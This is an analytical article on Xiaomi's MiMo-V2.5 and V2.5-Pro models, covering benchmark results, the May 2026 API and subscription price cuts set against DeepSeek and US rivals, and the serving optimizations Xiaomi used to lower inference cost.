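Some evidence supports this explanation. Among the 16 models that Tran and colleagues tested, those that used the browser more while building tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. The number of edits a model made was almost unrelated to its score.

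Other results from the same study make vision look less decisive. Among applications that started, problems with displaying pages or moving between them accounted for only 6% of failures, compared with 47% for missing features and 20% for problems with signing up or permissions. A screenshot can reveal some of those too, but often the model has not written the feature. GLM-5, which accepts only text, scored 23.4%, ahead of Kimi K2.5 (17.5%), which accepts images, though GLM-5 took about five times as long.

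The gap between the two MiMo models could also be partly luck. Most of the leading models in the study had standard errors of 4 to 5 points. With a standard error of 4.5 points on each score, two equally good models would differ by 8 points or more about one time in five. The uncertainty in the gap may be somewhat smaller, because both models built the same applications.

Tran and colleagues also had three models build the same six applications five times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro's applications averaged 19%, but another set it built from the same descriptions averaged 38% over repeated grading. A single attempt can therefore make a model look much better or worse than it usually is.

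The next generation offers a rough check on Vals AI's explanation, because V2.6-Pro has vision. In December, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) listed V2.6-Pro at 64.8% and the smaller V2.6-Flash at 56.6%. The larger model therefore led by 8 points, whereas V2.5-Pro had trailed V2.5 by 8. The result fits the explanation, but Xiaomi also changed the training between generations, and Vals AI now requires every step to work. Testing V2.5 with screenshots switched off would be more conclusive, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

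### Does the larger model's size help?

V2.5 also beat the Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1, scoring 60.7%, which Vals AI ranked first among open-weight models. Vision cannot easily explain this result, because models do the tasks on a command line. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the standard error is about 5 points and a narrow lead means little.

V2.5 also ranked third among open-weight models on Vals AI's multimodal index in June, with 52.8%. By August, the *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026) placed it 23rd of 33 models overall. It was the cheapest of them, at $0.03 per test. Kimi K2.6 scored 56.4% but cost $0.52 per test.

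V2.5 ranked one place above the Pro on Vals AI's main index. Vibe Code Bench makes up about a fifth of the multimodal index. If it had a similar weight in the main index, V2.5's 8-point advantage on that benchmark added about 1.5 points to its overall lead. Vals AI gives V2.5's overall score as 51.57% ± 1.57 points, so the two models could easily have ranked in the opposite order.

The base models give the clearest evidence that size helps. Xiaomi compared them on 20 tests, and the Pro scored higher on every one, typically by about 3 points. But on three tests with results for both the base and finished models, most of its lead disappeared after post-training. Xiaomi tested the base models, and Vals AI tested the finished ones.

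| Test | V2.5 base | Pro base | V2.5 finished | Pro finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 65.8 | 68.5 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 58.1 | 66.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 35.5 | 39.6 | about 81.5 | about 81.5 |

A likely reason is that the finished models can reason at length before they answer, which may make up for what a smaller model cannot recall or work out immediately. The benchmarks may also contain few questions that separate the two models.

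These results don't isolate the effect of size, because V2.5 also trained on 78% more tokens than the Pro and on a different mix of data. A text-only V2.5 trained like the Pro might have done worse, and a Pro with vision might have won on Vibe Code Bench. The results are still a good reason for buyers to try the smaller model first, especially for anything with a visible interface. Xiaomi recommended V2.5 for most agent work and for tasks that need quick responses, and the Pro for long, complex tasks.

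### Serving images and video

Images and video also need a different serving setup from text. The encoders have about 1 billion parameters in total, while the backbone has 310 billion. If the encoders and backbone run on the same processors, a long video can delay the backbone's other work.

Xiaomi therefore runs the encoders on separate servers, using a design from SGLang that splits encoding, prefill and decode. An encoder server processes the image or video and sends the results to a prefill server, which reads them with the text. Because the encoder is small, Xiaomi puts a complete copy on each processor instead of splitting one copy across several.

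*Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* reports that further changes doubled the encoders' throughput.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 15 | 30 |
| Average time per request | 78 ms | 80 ms |
| Time within which 90% of requests finish | 101 ms | 83 ms |

The encoders now handle twice as many requests at once, and the average request takes about as long as before. They combine images from different users into one batch, which keeps the processors busier. Xiaomi also moved image resizing and cutting from the CPU to the GPU, and the software now downloads the next files while the encoder processes the current ones.

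Encoding time fell the most for long videos. Software normally decodes a video in order, because most compressed frames record only how they differ from another frame. Xiaomi divides the list of frames it needs into sections and gives each section its own decoder, so several parts of the video decode at once. This cut the encoder's total time for a one-hour video from 156 seconds to 23. If parallel decoding alone produced that 6.8-fold speedup, Xiaomi must have used at least seven decoders.

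The servers also store encoded images for reuse, which matters for agents because they resend earlier screenshots at every step. Xiaomi originally sent images to the encoders in turn, so a repeated image often went to a server that had not encoded it. It now calculates a key for each image and uses it to choose the server, so the same image normally goes to the same server. The company reports a 30% improvement in the cache hit rate but does not give the rate itself. Encoders in the same machine can also share their stored results.

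## 26 and 27 May 2026: the new prices and what they do to a bill

Xiaomi charges separately for cached input, fresh input and output. Until the end of 26 May 2026, it doubled all three prices when a request's input exceeded 256,000 tokens. At midnight, it cut every price and dropped the surcharge for long inputs.

| Price per million tokens | Old, input up to 256,000 | Old, input above 256,000 | New, any length | Fall (shorter / longer inputs) |
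|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MiMo-V2.5-Pro** | | | | |
| Cached input | ¥1.40 ($0.20) | ¥2.80 ($0.40) | ¥0.025 ($0.0036) | 98% / 99% |
| Fresh input | ¥7 ($1.00) | ¥14 ($2.00) | ¥3 ($0.435) | 57% / 79% |
| Output | ¥21 ($3.00) | ¥42 ($6.00) | ¥6 ($0.87) | 71% / 86% |
| **MiMo-V2.5** | | | | |
| Cached input | ¥0.56 ($0.08) | ¥1.12 ($0.16) | ¥0.02 ($0.0028) | 96% / 98% |
| Fresh input | ¥2.80 ($0.40) | ¥5.60 ($0.80) | ¥1 ($0.14) | 64% / 82% |
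| Output | ¥14 ($2.00) | ¥28 ($4.00) | ¥2 ($0.28) | 86% / 93% |

The old prices come from the version of Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) dated 22 May, five days before the change. The new prices for V2.5 come from Xiaomi's product page, and those for the Pro come from token-plan.pages.dev, a site that compares AI subscriptions.

Some articles get the new prices wrong. Apidog, for example, gives the Pro's "new permanent" prices as $1.00, $3.00 and $0.20, which are the old prices for shorter inputs. It also says that a flat rate of $1 cut the price of long inputs by more than 90%, but the old rate was $2, so the cut would have been 50%.

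### Where "up to 99%" comes from

Only one of the twelve old prices fell by 99%, the one for the Pro's cached input in requests above 256,000 tokens. etnet's *【ＡＩ】小米MiMo-V2.5系列大模型API永久降價，減幅最多99%，全球同步調整* (2026) puts that cut at 99.11% and the smallest cut at 57%. Cached input for the Pro had cost half as much in shorter requests, so its price there fell by 98.21% to the same new level.

Few requests were long enough to get the full 99% price cut. In Zhu and colleagues' study of coding agents, the median step had about 119,000 tokens of history, less than half the old threshold. Most agent users would therefore have seen the price of cached input fall by 98%, and their total bills fall by less.

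### The bill for one agent session

Take the earlier example of a coding session with 100 steps and about 10 million input tokens, and suppose that the model writes 100,000 tokens of output. The history never exceeds about 200,000 tokens, so the lower of the old rates applies throughout. At a cache hit rate of 93%, the average Xiaomi reports for well-built harnesses, the Pro's bill is:

| | Tokens | Old cost | New cost |
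|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 9.3 million | $1.86 | $0.03 |
| Fresh input | 0.7 million | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $0.30 | $0.09 |
| Total | 10.1 million | $2.86 | $0.42 |

The total falls by 85%. Cached input used to make up 65% of the bill and now makes up 8%. Fresh input is 7% of the tokens the agent sends, but it now accounts for 72% of the cost.

If $h$ is the hit rate, the session costs, in dollars,

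$$C_{\text{old}} = 10.30 - 8.00\,h, \qquad C_{\text{new}} = 4.437 - 4.314\,h$$

| Cache hit rate | Old bill | New bill | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10.30 | $4.44 | 57% |
| 50% | $6.30 | $2.28 | 64% |
| 80% | $3.90 | $0.99 | 75% |
| 93% | $2.86 | $0.42 | 85% |
| 98% | $2.46 | $0.21 | 91% |

Customers without cache hits gained least. For example, a company that has the model summarise a million different documents sends each one only once, so it gets no cache hits, but its bill still fell by more than half.

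The cut also made a harness that keeps its cache hit rate high more valuable. Fresh input used to cost five times as much as cached input, and now it costs about 120 times as much. Raising the hit rate from 93% to 98% would have saved 14% under the old prices, but it halves the bill under the new ones. Reading a 200,000-token history from the cache costs less than a tenth of a cent, while a single cache miss on it costs about 9 cents, a fifth of the session's bill.

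The price of long sessions fell further because Xiaomi removed the surcharge. If the agent runs for 200 steps instead of 100, its history reaches 400,000 tokens and it sends about 40 million input tokens in total, more than half of them in requests above the old threshold. If Xiaomi charged the higher rate for every token in those requests, the session would have cost about $17 before the cut. It now costs about $1.53, or 91% less.

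The smaller V2.5 had a slightly larger percentage price cut than the Pro. Running the original 100-step session on V2.5 now costs $0.15, down 88% from $1.22. That is 36% of what the session costs on the Pro, compared with 43% before the cut, so there is a little more reason to try V2.5 first.

Web searches can now cost more than the model's tokens. Xiaomi listed searches separately at $5 per thousand outside China, so 85 searches cost as much as all the tokens in the example session.

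### The Token Plan

Xiaomi also changed its monthly subscription, promising five to eight times as much use at the same price. It refilled current subscribers' quotas but did not extend their subscriptions.

Xiaomi's *Subscription Instructions* of 29 April set a flat charge of two credits per V2.5-Pro token and one per V2.5 token, whether the token was cached input, fresh input or output. The new version raises the quotas at least fiftyfold but charges far more credits for most tokens. Each V2.5-Pro token now uses 2.5 credits for cached input, 300 for fresh input and 600 for output.

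The example session used 20.2 million credits under the old rules and uses about 293 million under the new ones. A month's quota covers this many such sessions with the Pro model:

| Plan | Monthly price | Old quota (credits) | New quota (credits) | Sessions before | Sessions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | ¥39 ($6) | 60 million | 4.1 billion | 3 | 14 |
| Standard | ¥99 ($16) | 200 million | 11 billion | 10 | 38 |
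| Pro | ¥329 ($50) | 700 million | 38 billion | 35 | 130 |
| Max | ¥659 ($100) | 1.6 billion | 82 billion | 79 | 280 |

That is 3.5 to 4.7 times as many sessions, short of the promised five to eight. With the smaller V2.5, it is 4.8 to 6.4 times as many. A subscriber with this mix of input and output would need a hit rate of about 96 to 98.5% to get five to eight times as much use of V2.5-Pro from the Max plan.

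Xiaomi's own estimates are also lower than its promise. It estimates how many "rounds of medium to complex tasks" each plan covers with V2.5. That number quadrupled for Standard, Pro and Max, rising from 3,200 to 12,800 for Max. Lite's rose only from 120 to 200, which is probably a mistake, since its quota grew by more than any other plan's.

Subscribers with few cache hits lost out. Someone on the Max plan who used V2.5-Pro without any cache hits could previously run 79 of these sessions a month and can now run only 27. Max subscribers need a hit rate of about 68% to get as much from V2.5-Pro as before, and Lite subscribers need about 56%. Most coding agents have much higher hit rates, and Xiaomi allows subscribers to use the plan only in programming tools, so probably few people were worse off.

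The change was less favorable to anyone still using the older V2-Pro. A cached token for that model rose from 2 credits to 140, and the number of sessions in the Max plan fell from 79 to 41. This gave subscribers a strong reason to move to V2.5-Pro.

At the new rates, 100 million credits buy exactly what ¥1 buys through the API, so the plans now work much like prepaid API credit that expires each month. Lite gives ¥41 of API use for ¥39, a 5% discount, and Max gives ¥820 for ¥659, a 20% discount. Under the old rules, the sessions covered by Max would have cost about ¥1,590 through the API, so the plan saved 58%.

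Outside China, the two smaller plans save nothing at full price. The $6 Lite plan's quota is worth about $5.95, and the $16 Standard plan's is worth about $15.95. A subscriber can still save through the introductory discounts or by working between midnight and 8:00 Beijing time, when Xiaomi charges 20% fewer credits. That window falls within the working day in much of the Americas. Anyone else who does not expect to use the whole quota would pay less through the API.

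### DeepSeek had set the same prices

Xiaomi took its new prices from DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V4-Pro launched in late April, and *Xiaomi Slashes Token Prices by Up to 99%*, SuanNi's account of the price war, gives the model's early list prices as 0.1 yuan for cached input, 12 yuan for fresh input and 24 yuan for output. DeepSeek soon cut all three by 75% in a temporary promotion, to the 0.025, 3 and 6 yuan that Xiaomi later charged.

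DeepSeek had planned to end the promotion on 5 May but extended it to the end of the month. On 22 May it announced that it would keep the lower price permanently, as Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. The notice quoted in Hacker News' *DeepSeek makes the V4 Pro price discount permanent* set the price at "1/4 of the original price" once the promotion ended. In dollars, the output price fell from $3.48 to $0.87, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*.

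The smaller models' prices match too. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4-Flash at $0.0028, $0.14 and $0.28, the same three prices as MiMo-V2.5. According to SuanNi, Lei Jun pointed out on Weibo that the Pro's new prices equalled V4-Pro's. Two companies with different models and servers are very unlikely to have identical costs behind all six prices. Xiaomi's engineers had lowered the cost of serving the models, but the company almost certainly chose the exact prices to match DeepSeek's.

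While Xiaomi cut its prices, much of the market was raising them. Caixin reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter. SuanNi reports that Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud raised AI-related prices in mid-May. But on 26 May Alibaba offered its Qwen3.7-Max model at half price, with some free daily use.

Caixin reports that daily use of V2.5-Pro on OpenRouter rose by 111% after Xiaomi announced the price cut. Some of that increase was probably people trying the model at its new price, so the figure alone does not show how many kept using it.

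DeepSeek's "permanent" price lasted less than three months. DeepSeek (2026) announced new prices when it released the finished version of V4-Pro in August. From 16:00 UTC on 16 August, it charged $0.022 for cached input, $0.66 for fresh input and $1.98 for output, and doubled those rates on weekdays during most of the Chinese working day. The example session would cost $0.86 at the lower rates and $1.73 at the higher ones, two to four times as much as with V2.5-Pro. The November version of Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) still lists V2.5-Pro's May prices for V2.6-Pro.

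### How the price compared with US models

The US companies' list prices that spring were much higher. The table shows what the same session would cost at those prices if every model used the same number of tokens.

| Model | Cached input, per million | Fresh input, per million | Output, per million | Session, 93% hits | Session, no hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, new price | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.42 | $4.44 |
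| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, old price | $0.20 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $2.86 | $10.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.20 | $2.00 | $12.00 | $4.46 | $21.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.25 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $5.58 | $26.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $10.65 | $52.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $11.15 | $53.00 |

These prices come from Google, OpenAI's *API Pricing* and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). Anthropic charges $6.25 instead of $5 for fresh Opus input that it stores for reuse. At that rate for all the fresh input, the Opus session would cost $11.53. Xiaomi was not charging for storage at the time.

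For this session, V2.5-Pro cost about a quarter as much as Opus or GPT-5.5 before the cut and about one twenty-fifth as much afterwards. The difference is now so large mainly because the US companies charge a tenth of their normal input price for cached tokens, while Xiaomi charges less than a hundredth of its own. Without cache hits, V2.5-Pro costs about one twelfth as much.

OpenAI had also doubled its flagship price from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Xiaomi charged a flat rate regardless of input length, but OpenAI charged twice as much for GPT-5.5 input, and 1.5 times as much for output, when a request had more than 272,000 input tokens. Google had a similar surcharge above 200,000 tokens. Anthropic, like Xiaomi, had none for its two newest Opus models.

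A finished job can cost more than the session price, because V2.5-Pro may need more attempts than Opus and someone may have to find and repair its mistakes. V2.5-Pro costs about $10 less than Opus for this session, which pays for ten minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour. If it takes up more than ten extra minutes of that time, it is the more expensive choice. Where a program can check the results automatically, V2.5-Pro can fail many times and still cost less.

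## 30 May 2026: how Xiaomi lowered the cost of serving the model

Three days after the price cut, Xiaomi published *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*, an engineering account of how it had made the V2.5 models cheaper to run. In July it released the account as a paper, with 30 listed contributors and Luo Fuli as corresponding author. Most of the work deals with excess KV cache storage. V2.5-Pro's design needs only about a seventh of the usual KV cache for long texts, but Xiaomi's servers at first stored the full amount.

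### A saving lost in software

Xiaomi built its API service on SGLang 0.5.5. In that version, HiCache, the part of SGLang that keeps caches for later requests, did not properly support sliding-window layers, so it stored every token's keys and values in all 70 layers, although 60 of them use only the last 128 tokens. This did not make the answers worse, but at one byte per number, a 100,000-token session took up about 17.9 GB instead of 2.6 GB.

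HiCache exists because GPU memory fills up quickly. Xie (2025), in *SGLang HiCache*, explains that without it, a busy server has to delete most old caches to make room for new ones. HiCache moves them to slower storage instead:

| Tier | Where the cache is | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First | GPU memory | The processors read it directly, but it is small |
| Second | CPU memory of the same machine | Larger, and quick to copy to the GPU |
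| Third | Disks and other machines' memory | Largest, but slower and less predictable |

The unneeded entries therefore took up space in all three tiers and slowed down every transfer between them.

### Two pools of memory

Xiaomi's first remedy was to divide the cache memory into two pools. The global layers' pool grows with the text, while the sliding layers' pool holds little more than the window. The rest of the software still works with a single sequence of tokens. It finds each token by its place in the global pool, and a second table shows whether the token also has a slot in the sliding pool. A server checks that both pools have enough room before accepting a request.

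The server frees old sliding entries after each block of a long input, at regular intervals while the model writes, and at the end of the request. When it copies a cache to another tier, it copies only the sliding entries still within the window.

Xiaomi puts the gain in capacity at about 7 times overall and about 5 times in decode. *MiMo-V2.5 Series Inference Full-Link Optimization*, a revised English version from June, gives the decode figure as "nearly 5 times". Seven is the ratio of 70 layers to 10, the most the design could save. The servers probably achieved something closer to 5, since Xiaomi also used that figure in the price announcement for the number of tokens it could cache.

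Some shortfall is to be expected because the servers free old entries in batches and need spare room in the sliding pool. If each sliding layer had room for one token for every 15 in a global layer, the gain would be exactly fivefold, but Xiaomi has not published the ratio it uses.

The extra capacity matters most during decode, where each processor must work on many requests at once to be economical. If every layer cached every token, at two bytes per number, sixteen H200 processors with about 540 GB left for caches could hold only 15 sessions of 100,000 tokens. A fivefold increase in capacity would raise that to about 75.

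Smaller caches are also faster to reload from CPU memory. HiCache can load one layer's cache while the processors work on an earlier layer, but the processors have to wait if the data arrives late. For a session of 100,000 tokens, a global layer needs 256 MB and a sliding layer only 0.3 MB. The six or seven sliding layers between most global layers therefore give the next large transfer time to finish. Xiaomi says this reduces the overhead of reading the cache to nearly zero, but gives no timings.

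### When a stored beginning is safe to reuse

The second remedy concerns how a server recognises text it has already processed. SGLang records earlier requests in a prefix tree, in which requests that start with the same tokens share a branch until they differ. Identical opening tokens always have the same keys and values, so if every layer is global, the server can reuse their cached keys and values up to the first difference.

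With sliding layers, this rule can produce a false match. Suppose the window is 4 tokens and every word is one token. The server has processed a request of 12 words and now receives a new one with the same first 10 words. In the sliding layers, it has kept words 9 to 12 of the old request, and also words 3 to 6 because many requests start with the same six words.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
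|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old request | Fix | the | bug | in | the | parser | and | then | run | all | the | tests |
| New request | Fix | the | bug | in | the | parser | and | then | run | all | benchmarks | |
| In the global pool | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In the sliding pool | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |

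Under the old rule, the server would reuse 10 tokens and start computing at "benchmarks". The sliding layers need the four tokens before that word, 7 to 10, but 7 and 8 are gone. Their slots may be empty or may contain data from another request. The model would read those slots anyway and produce a worse answer, with no error message.

Xiaomi's new rule counts a match only if its last 4 tokens (128 in the real model) are all still in the sliding pool. A match of 10 tokens fails because tokens 7 and 8 are missing, and matches of 9, 8 and 7 tokens fail for the same reason. A match of 6 works because tokens 3 to 6 are still in the pool. The server reuses tokens 1 to 6 and recomputes tokens 7 to 10 along with the new word.

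An agent that continues its own session loses little under this rule, because the match normally ends where the last request ended and the server still has that window. The loss is larger when many users share a long set of standing instructions and then ask different things, because their requests diverge in the middle of what the server stored, where the sliding entries are usually gone.

Xiaomi therefore keeps extra windows at fixed positions in short and medium-length texts. Each one takes up about 20 MB, as much as the global layers need for 768 tokens, so saving one every 8,000 tokens would make the cache about 10% larger. Xiaomi does not say how far apart it puts them.

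Xiaomi concedes that the stricter rule slightly lowers the hit rate for a given number of stored tokens. But the same storage now holds several times as many tokens, so the hit rate rises overall.

Other groups have described the same problem. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper on moving caches between data centres, says a server can reuse sliding-window data only when the cached length matches exactly. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes a version of the prefix tree for SGLang that also requires an unbroken window at the end of a match.

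SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* describes a different SGLang bug, one that a speed test would have missed. SGLang was putting cached data in the wrong positions when it moved the data between certain prefill and decode servers. In a retrieval test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the model found 2 of 128 facts before the fix and all 128 afterwards.

### Keeping the three tiers in step

Each tier has its own record of which sliding entries it still holds, and these records can become different because data moves between tiers in the background. If a tier has the global entries for a text but not the sliding entries for the end of that text, the new rule shortens the match and the server has to recompute the rest.

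Xiaomi's servers check for such gaps when they finish reading an input or merge two branches of the prefix tree. If the GPU has sliding entries that the CPU memory lacks, the servers copy them to the CPU memory. Entries missing only from the GPU need no special repair, since the next transfer to the GPU fills the gap.

The third tier deleted some popular text because it appeared unused. A server that used the same prompt beginning all day always found it in its own memory and never requested it from the third tier. Once the third tier had deleted the text, other machines could no longer get it from there. Xiaomi's servers now query the third tier for such text from time to time so that it counts as recently used.

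### GCache: spare disks as the third tier

The third tier is GCache, a storage system that Xiaomi's storage team first built to speed up training. It uses some of the CPU memory and the built-in solid-state disks of the machines that already run the model, whereas other companies often use dedicated storage machines. Xiaomi puts the additional storage cost at zero. That is fair if it counts only purchases, since Xiaomi had already bought the disks, but the disks still wear out and the memory is no longer available for other work.

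GCache uses a cache entry's key to calculate which machine should hold it, so no central server has to handle every read. It moves entries that nobody has used for a while from memory to disk, and back again if their session becomes active. Cached data also stays in memory when the software restarts.

In Xiaomi's benchmark, a single process read 170 GB per second over the network in blocks of 1 MB. At that rate, the cache for a 100,000-token session would arrive in about 15 milliseconds, compared with about 105 milliseconds if it covered all 70 layers in full. These are best cases, because in practice many requests share the network and data on disk takes longer to read.

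GCache keeps only one copy of each entry, which saves space but means that a machine failure can lose data. GPU machines break down often, and Xiaomi says that a machine hosting GCache has failed almost every day since launch. The company tries to detect failing hardware early and move the data elsewhere. It also groups sessions before assigning them to machines, so that one failure affects fewer sessions.

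When a machine fails without warning, GCache's software times out after a short wait and the server recomputes the missing text. In the median step of Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, losing the whole history would mean processing about 120,000 tokens instead of 875. Xiaomi says most users barely notice, but it has not published how much it recomputes. It also doesn't say whether customers pay the much higher price of fresh input when its own machines fail.

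### Hit rates of 93% and more

Smaller caches and a large third tier let Xiaomi keep each session's history for longer. If full-size caches filled the available storage in two hours, caches a seventh of the size would take 14 hours to fill it with the same traffic, and a user who returned three hours later would still get a cache hit. This addresses the main cause of misses in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, which was users pausing for too long.

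Xiaomi's average hit rate is 93%, and its heaviest users reach 95% or more. At 95%, the server computes 5% of the input instead of 7%, a reduction of more than a quarter.

The 93% average is probably higher than the hit rate across the whole service, because Xiaomi includes only what it calls mainstream, high-quality harnesses. Xiaomi also gives no hit rate from before the changes, so we can't tell how much they raised it. Coding agents repeat so much text that even an ordinary cache can reach a high hit rate if it has enough space.

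A test by the hosting company Novita AI, which Xie quotes, supports the idea that a third tier raises hit rates. When Novita added a third tier to HiCache for a coding agent running on a Qwen model, the hit rate rose from 40% to 80% and the average wait for the first token fell by 56%.

LMSYS ran a more controlled test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also has sliding-window layers. The test ran on four H200 processors and simulated 48 users, each sending about 4,000 new tokens per round for 60 rounds.

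| Storage for the cache | Input tokens handled per second |
|---|---|
| GPU memory only | 9,400 |
| GPU and CPU memory | 14,300 |
| GPU and CPU memory, plus a third tier of about 500 GB | 145,500 |

These counts include tokens read from the cache. With the third tier, the hit rate stayed near 98%. That is almost the maximum possible in this test, because one-sixtieth of the text is new even in the last round. Users in the test never paused for hours and no machines failed, so results with real traffic would be worse. But the tenfold gain from the third tier shows how much a service can lose when its caches don't fit.

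### Which server gets a request

A cache helps most when the request goes to the server that already has it. If a server has the text in neither GPU nor CPU memory, it has to fetch it from the third tier before it can start. Xiaomi therefore wrote its own router, LLM-Router, which sends each request to the prefill server with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{share of the input already cached} - \text{load}$$

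Here $w$ sets how much the cache counts compared with the server's workload. If $w$ is 1, a server that has cached 90% of the input and has a load of 0.5 scores 0.4. A second server with 20% of the input cached and a load of 0.1 scores 0.1, so the request goes to the first. If the first server's load rises to 0.9, its score falls to 0 and the request goes to the second. Without the load term, requests containing the most popular text would keep going to the same server and overload it.

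Xiaomi reports that this raised hits in the second tier by about 25% and the input each machine could process by about 30%. It doesn't say whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points, so a hit rate of 60%, for example, could have risen to either 75% or 85%.

The router also keeps its records in a shared database. Copies of SGLang's early router did not share their records, so if one copy crashed, or a request went through another, the router could no longer find the server that had the user's history.

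Xiaomi also changed the order in which waiting requests run, and now starts with the request that has the fewest uncached tokens. Suppose a request with 50,000 tokens, none of them cached, arrives just before one with 100,000 tokens, of which 98,000 are cached. If they ran in order of arrival, the second request would have to wait while 50,000 tokens were processed, even though it needs only 2,000 processed itself. To stop large uncached requests from waiting forever, the router also takes into account how long each request has already waited.

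For long requests, the time within which 90% of users received their first token fell by 30.5%, while short requests took about as long as before. Xiaomi compared waiting times at four percentiles but gives a figure only for the 90th, which it describes as a reduction of "up to 30%". The wait for a typical long request may have fallen by less.

### Faster prefill

Xiaomi's largest reported speed gain for prefill came from putting more experts on each processor. When the sliding layers stored everything, the caches took up so much memory that Xiaomi had to spread the experts over a large group of processors. The two pools freed enough memory to halve the number of processors in the group.

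Xiaomi has not published the sizes, but a change from 32 processors to 16, for example, would double the number of experts on each processor from 12 to 24 of the 384 per layer, and increase the memory their weights take up from about 31 GB to 63 GB. In return, less data travels between machines, fewer processors have to wait for each other, and the work is divided more evenly. Xiaomi puts the gain in "end-to-end performance" at about 40%.

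Tokens were already spread fairly evenly across the experts. On average, a processor handled 85% as many tokens as the busiest one in its group, so Xiaomi added no software to redistribute the work.

Xiaomi also sorts requests into three classes by length: up to 64,000 tokens, 64,000 to 256,000, and 256,000 to 1 million. The processors in a group have to wait for each other after each layer's attention step, so one working on an input with 900,000 tokens of history delays the others even if their inputs are short. Grouping requests of similar length reduces this waiting. Xiaomi says throughput rose significantly but gives no number.

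Sorting does not reduce the work that long requests require. With a million tokens in the cache, Xiaomi measured 12% of top speed, so each block of new input takes roughly eight times as long. If the extra work grows in proportion to the history, as it does in the global layers, the median coding-agent step would run at a little over half of top speed. But since 27 May Xiaomi has charged the same price per token at every length, so revenue from short requests now helps cover the cost of serving long ones.

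A further 10% came from switching off one setting in Ubuntu. The setting, which automatically moves data closer to the processor cores that use it, conflicted with SGLang and caused random pauses. A pause on one processor held up all the others in its group. This gain came from fixing a configuration fault rather than from an advance in technique, which suggests that Xiaomi's service was not well tuned to begin with.

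### Faster decode

Xiaomi runs prefill and decode on separate servers. The decode servers used to reserve GPU memory for requests that had not yet arrived. They now reserve ordinary CPU memory and move the data to the GPU when the model is ready to generate output. Xiaomi also reduced the memory that the GPU software sets aside for its own use. Both changes leave more GPU memory for active requests, but Xiaomi reports no separate figures for them.

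The more visible change was to multi-token prediction. Xiaomi's servers had not run the three drafting modules during prefill, so the modules' own sliding-window caches held no valid data about the input when an answer began. Most of their guesses were wrong until the model had written 128 tokens and filled the window with its own output.

This affects coding agents more than most users because agents generate so few tokens at a time. The median output in Zhu and colleagues' study was 214 tokens, and about 60% of an output that length would fall within the slow part.

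Xiaomi now also runs the modules during prefill and stores their caches in the second and third tiers. It reports a speed-up of 2.3 times for the first 128 output tokens and 1.5 times for the next 128. At those rates, a 214-token answer would take a little over half as long to write. Xiaomi does not state the baseline. The smaller gain after 128 tokens is consistent with a comparison against the old servers, which recovered by themselves at that point. If that is the baseline, part of the 2.3-times speed-up is speed the modules should have provided from the start.

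### How much cheaper did serving become?

Xiaomi has not published a cost per token from before or after the work. In the price announcement, Xiaomi says the changes lowered the cost, but not by how much. The gains it reports come from its own traffic, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements because Xiaomi has not disclosed which processors it used, how many it had, or what mix of requests they handled.

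The gains of 30% from routing, 40% from the smaller expert groups and 10% from the Ubuntu setting cannot reliably be multiplied to get a doubling of the servers' output. Xiaomi does not say whether it measured each change on top of the others. The 30% is input per machine, while the other two are "end-to-end performance", which Xiaomi does not define. The gains also overlap. The smaller groups were possible only because of the two pools, and better routing saves less when the hit rate is already high.

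Xiaomi compares its servers with its own earlier ones, which stored about seven times as much cache as they needed to. A competitor whose software already handled its own model well would have had less to gain, so the figures are little help in judging whether Xiaomi's service is now cheaper to run than anyone else's.

Some dates are also missing. The announcement of 26 May credits the sliding-window support in HiCache, the new arrangement of experts and the length classes, so those were in use by the price cut. It does not mention the router or the change to multi-token prediction, and the later account does not date them.

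Even so, the main claim is credible. The sevenfold waste follows from the model's published dimensions, and tests by LMSYS and Novita AI show that more cache storage can greatly increase how much work a server can handle. The saving per token is much harder to estimate.

### What others can use

Xiaomi says it has contributed "a subset" of the work to SGLang. It identifies only one part, the improved serving of images and video for the smaller V2.5, which it was still submitting at the time. Its engineers had also worked on SGLang's support for V2-Flash in December 2025. LMSYS ran its speed tests then on Xiaomi's modified version of SGLang and expected to add the improvements to the main version.

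Anyone running the weights can now get several of the same improvements from SGLang. SGLang's May 2026 notes for version 0.5.11 list support for both V2.5 models and for reusing cached text on separate decode servers. The notes for version 0.5.12, from the same month, add sliding-window support in HiCache. SGLang does not say in either set of notes whether any of these changes came from Xiaomi. LMSYS credits Alibaba Cloud, Thinking Machines Lab and others for work on the new prefix tree, but not Xiaomi.

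| Xiaomi's improvement | Public equivalent |
|---|---|
| Two memory pools | In SGLang |
| Prefix tree that checks the window | In SGLang |
| GCache | Mooncake or 3FS, two storage systems that work with HiCache |
| Routing by cached text | In SGLang |
| Ubuntu setting | Anyone can switch it off |

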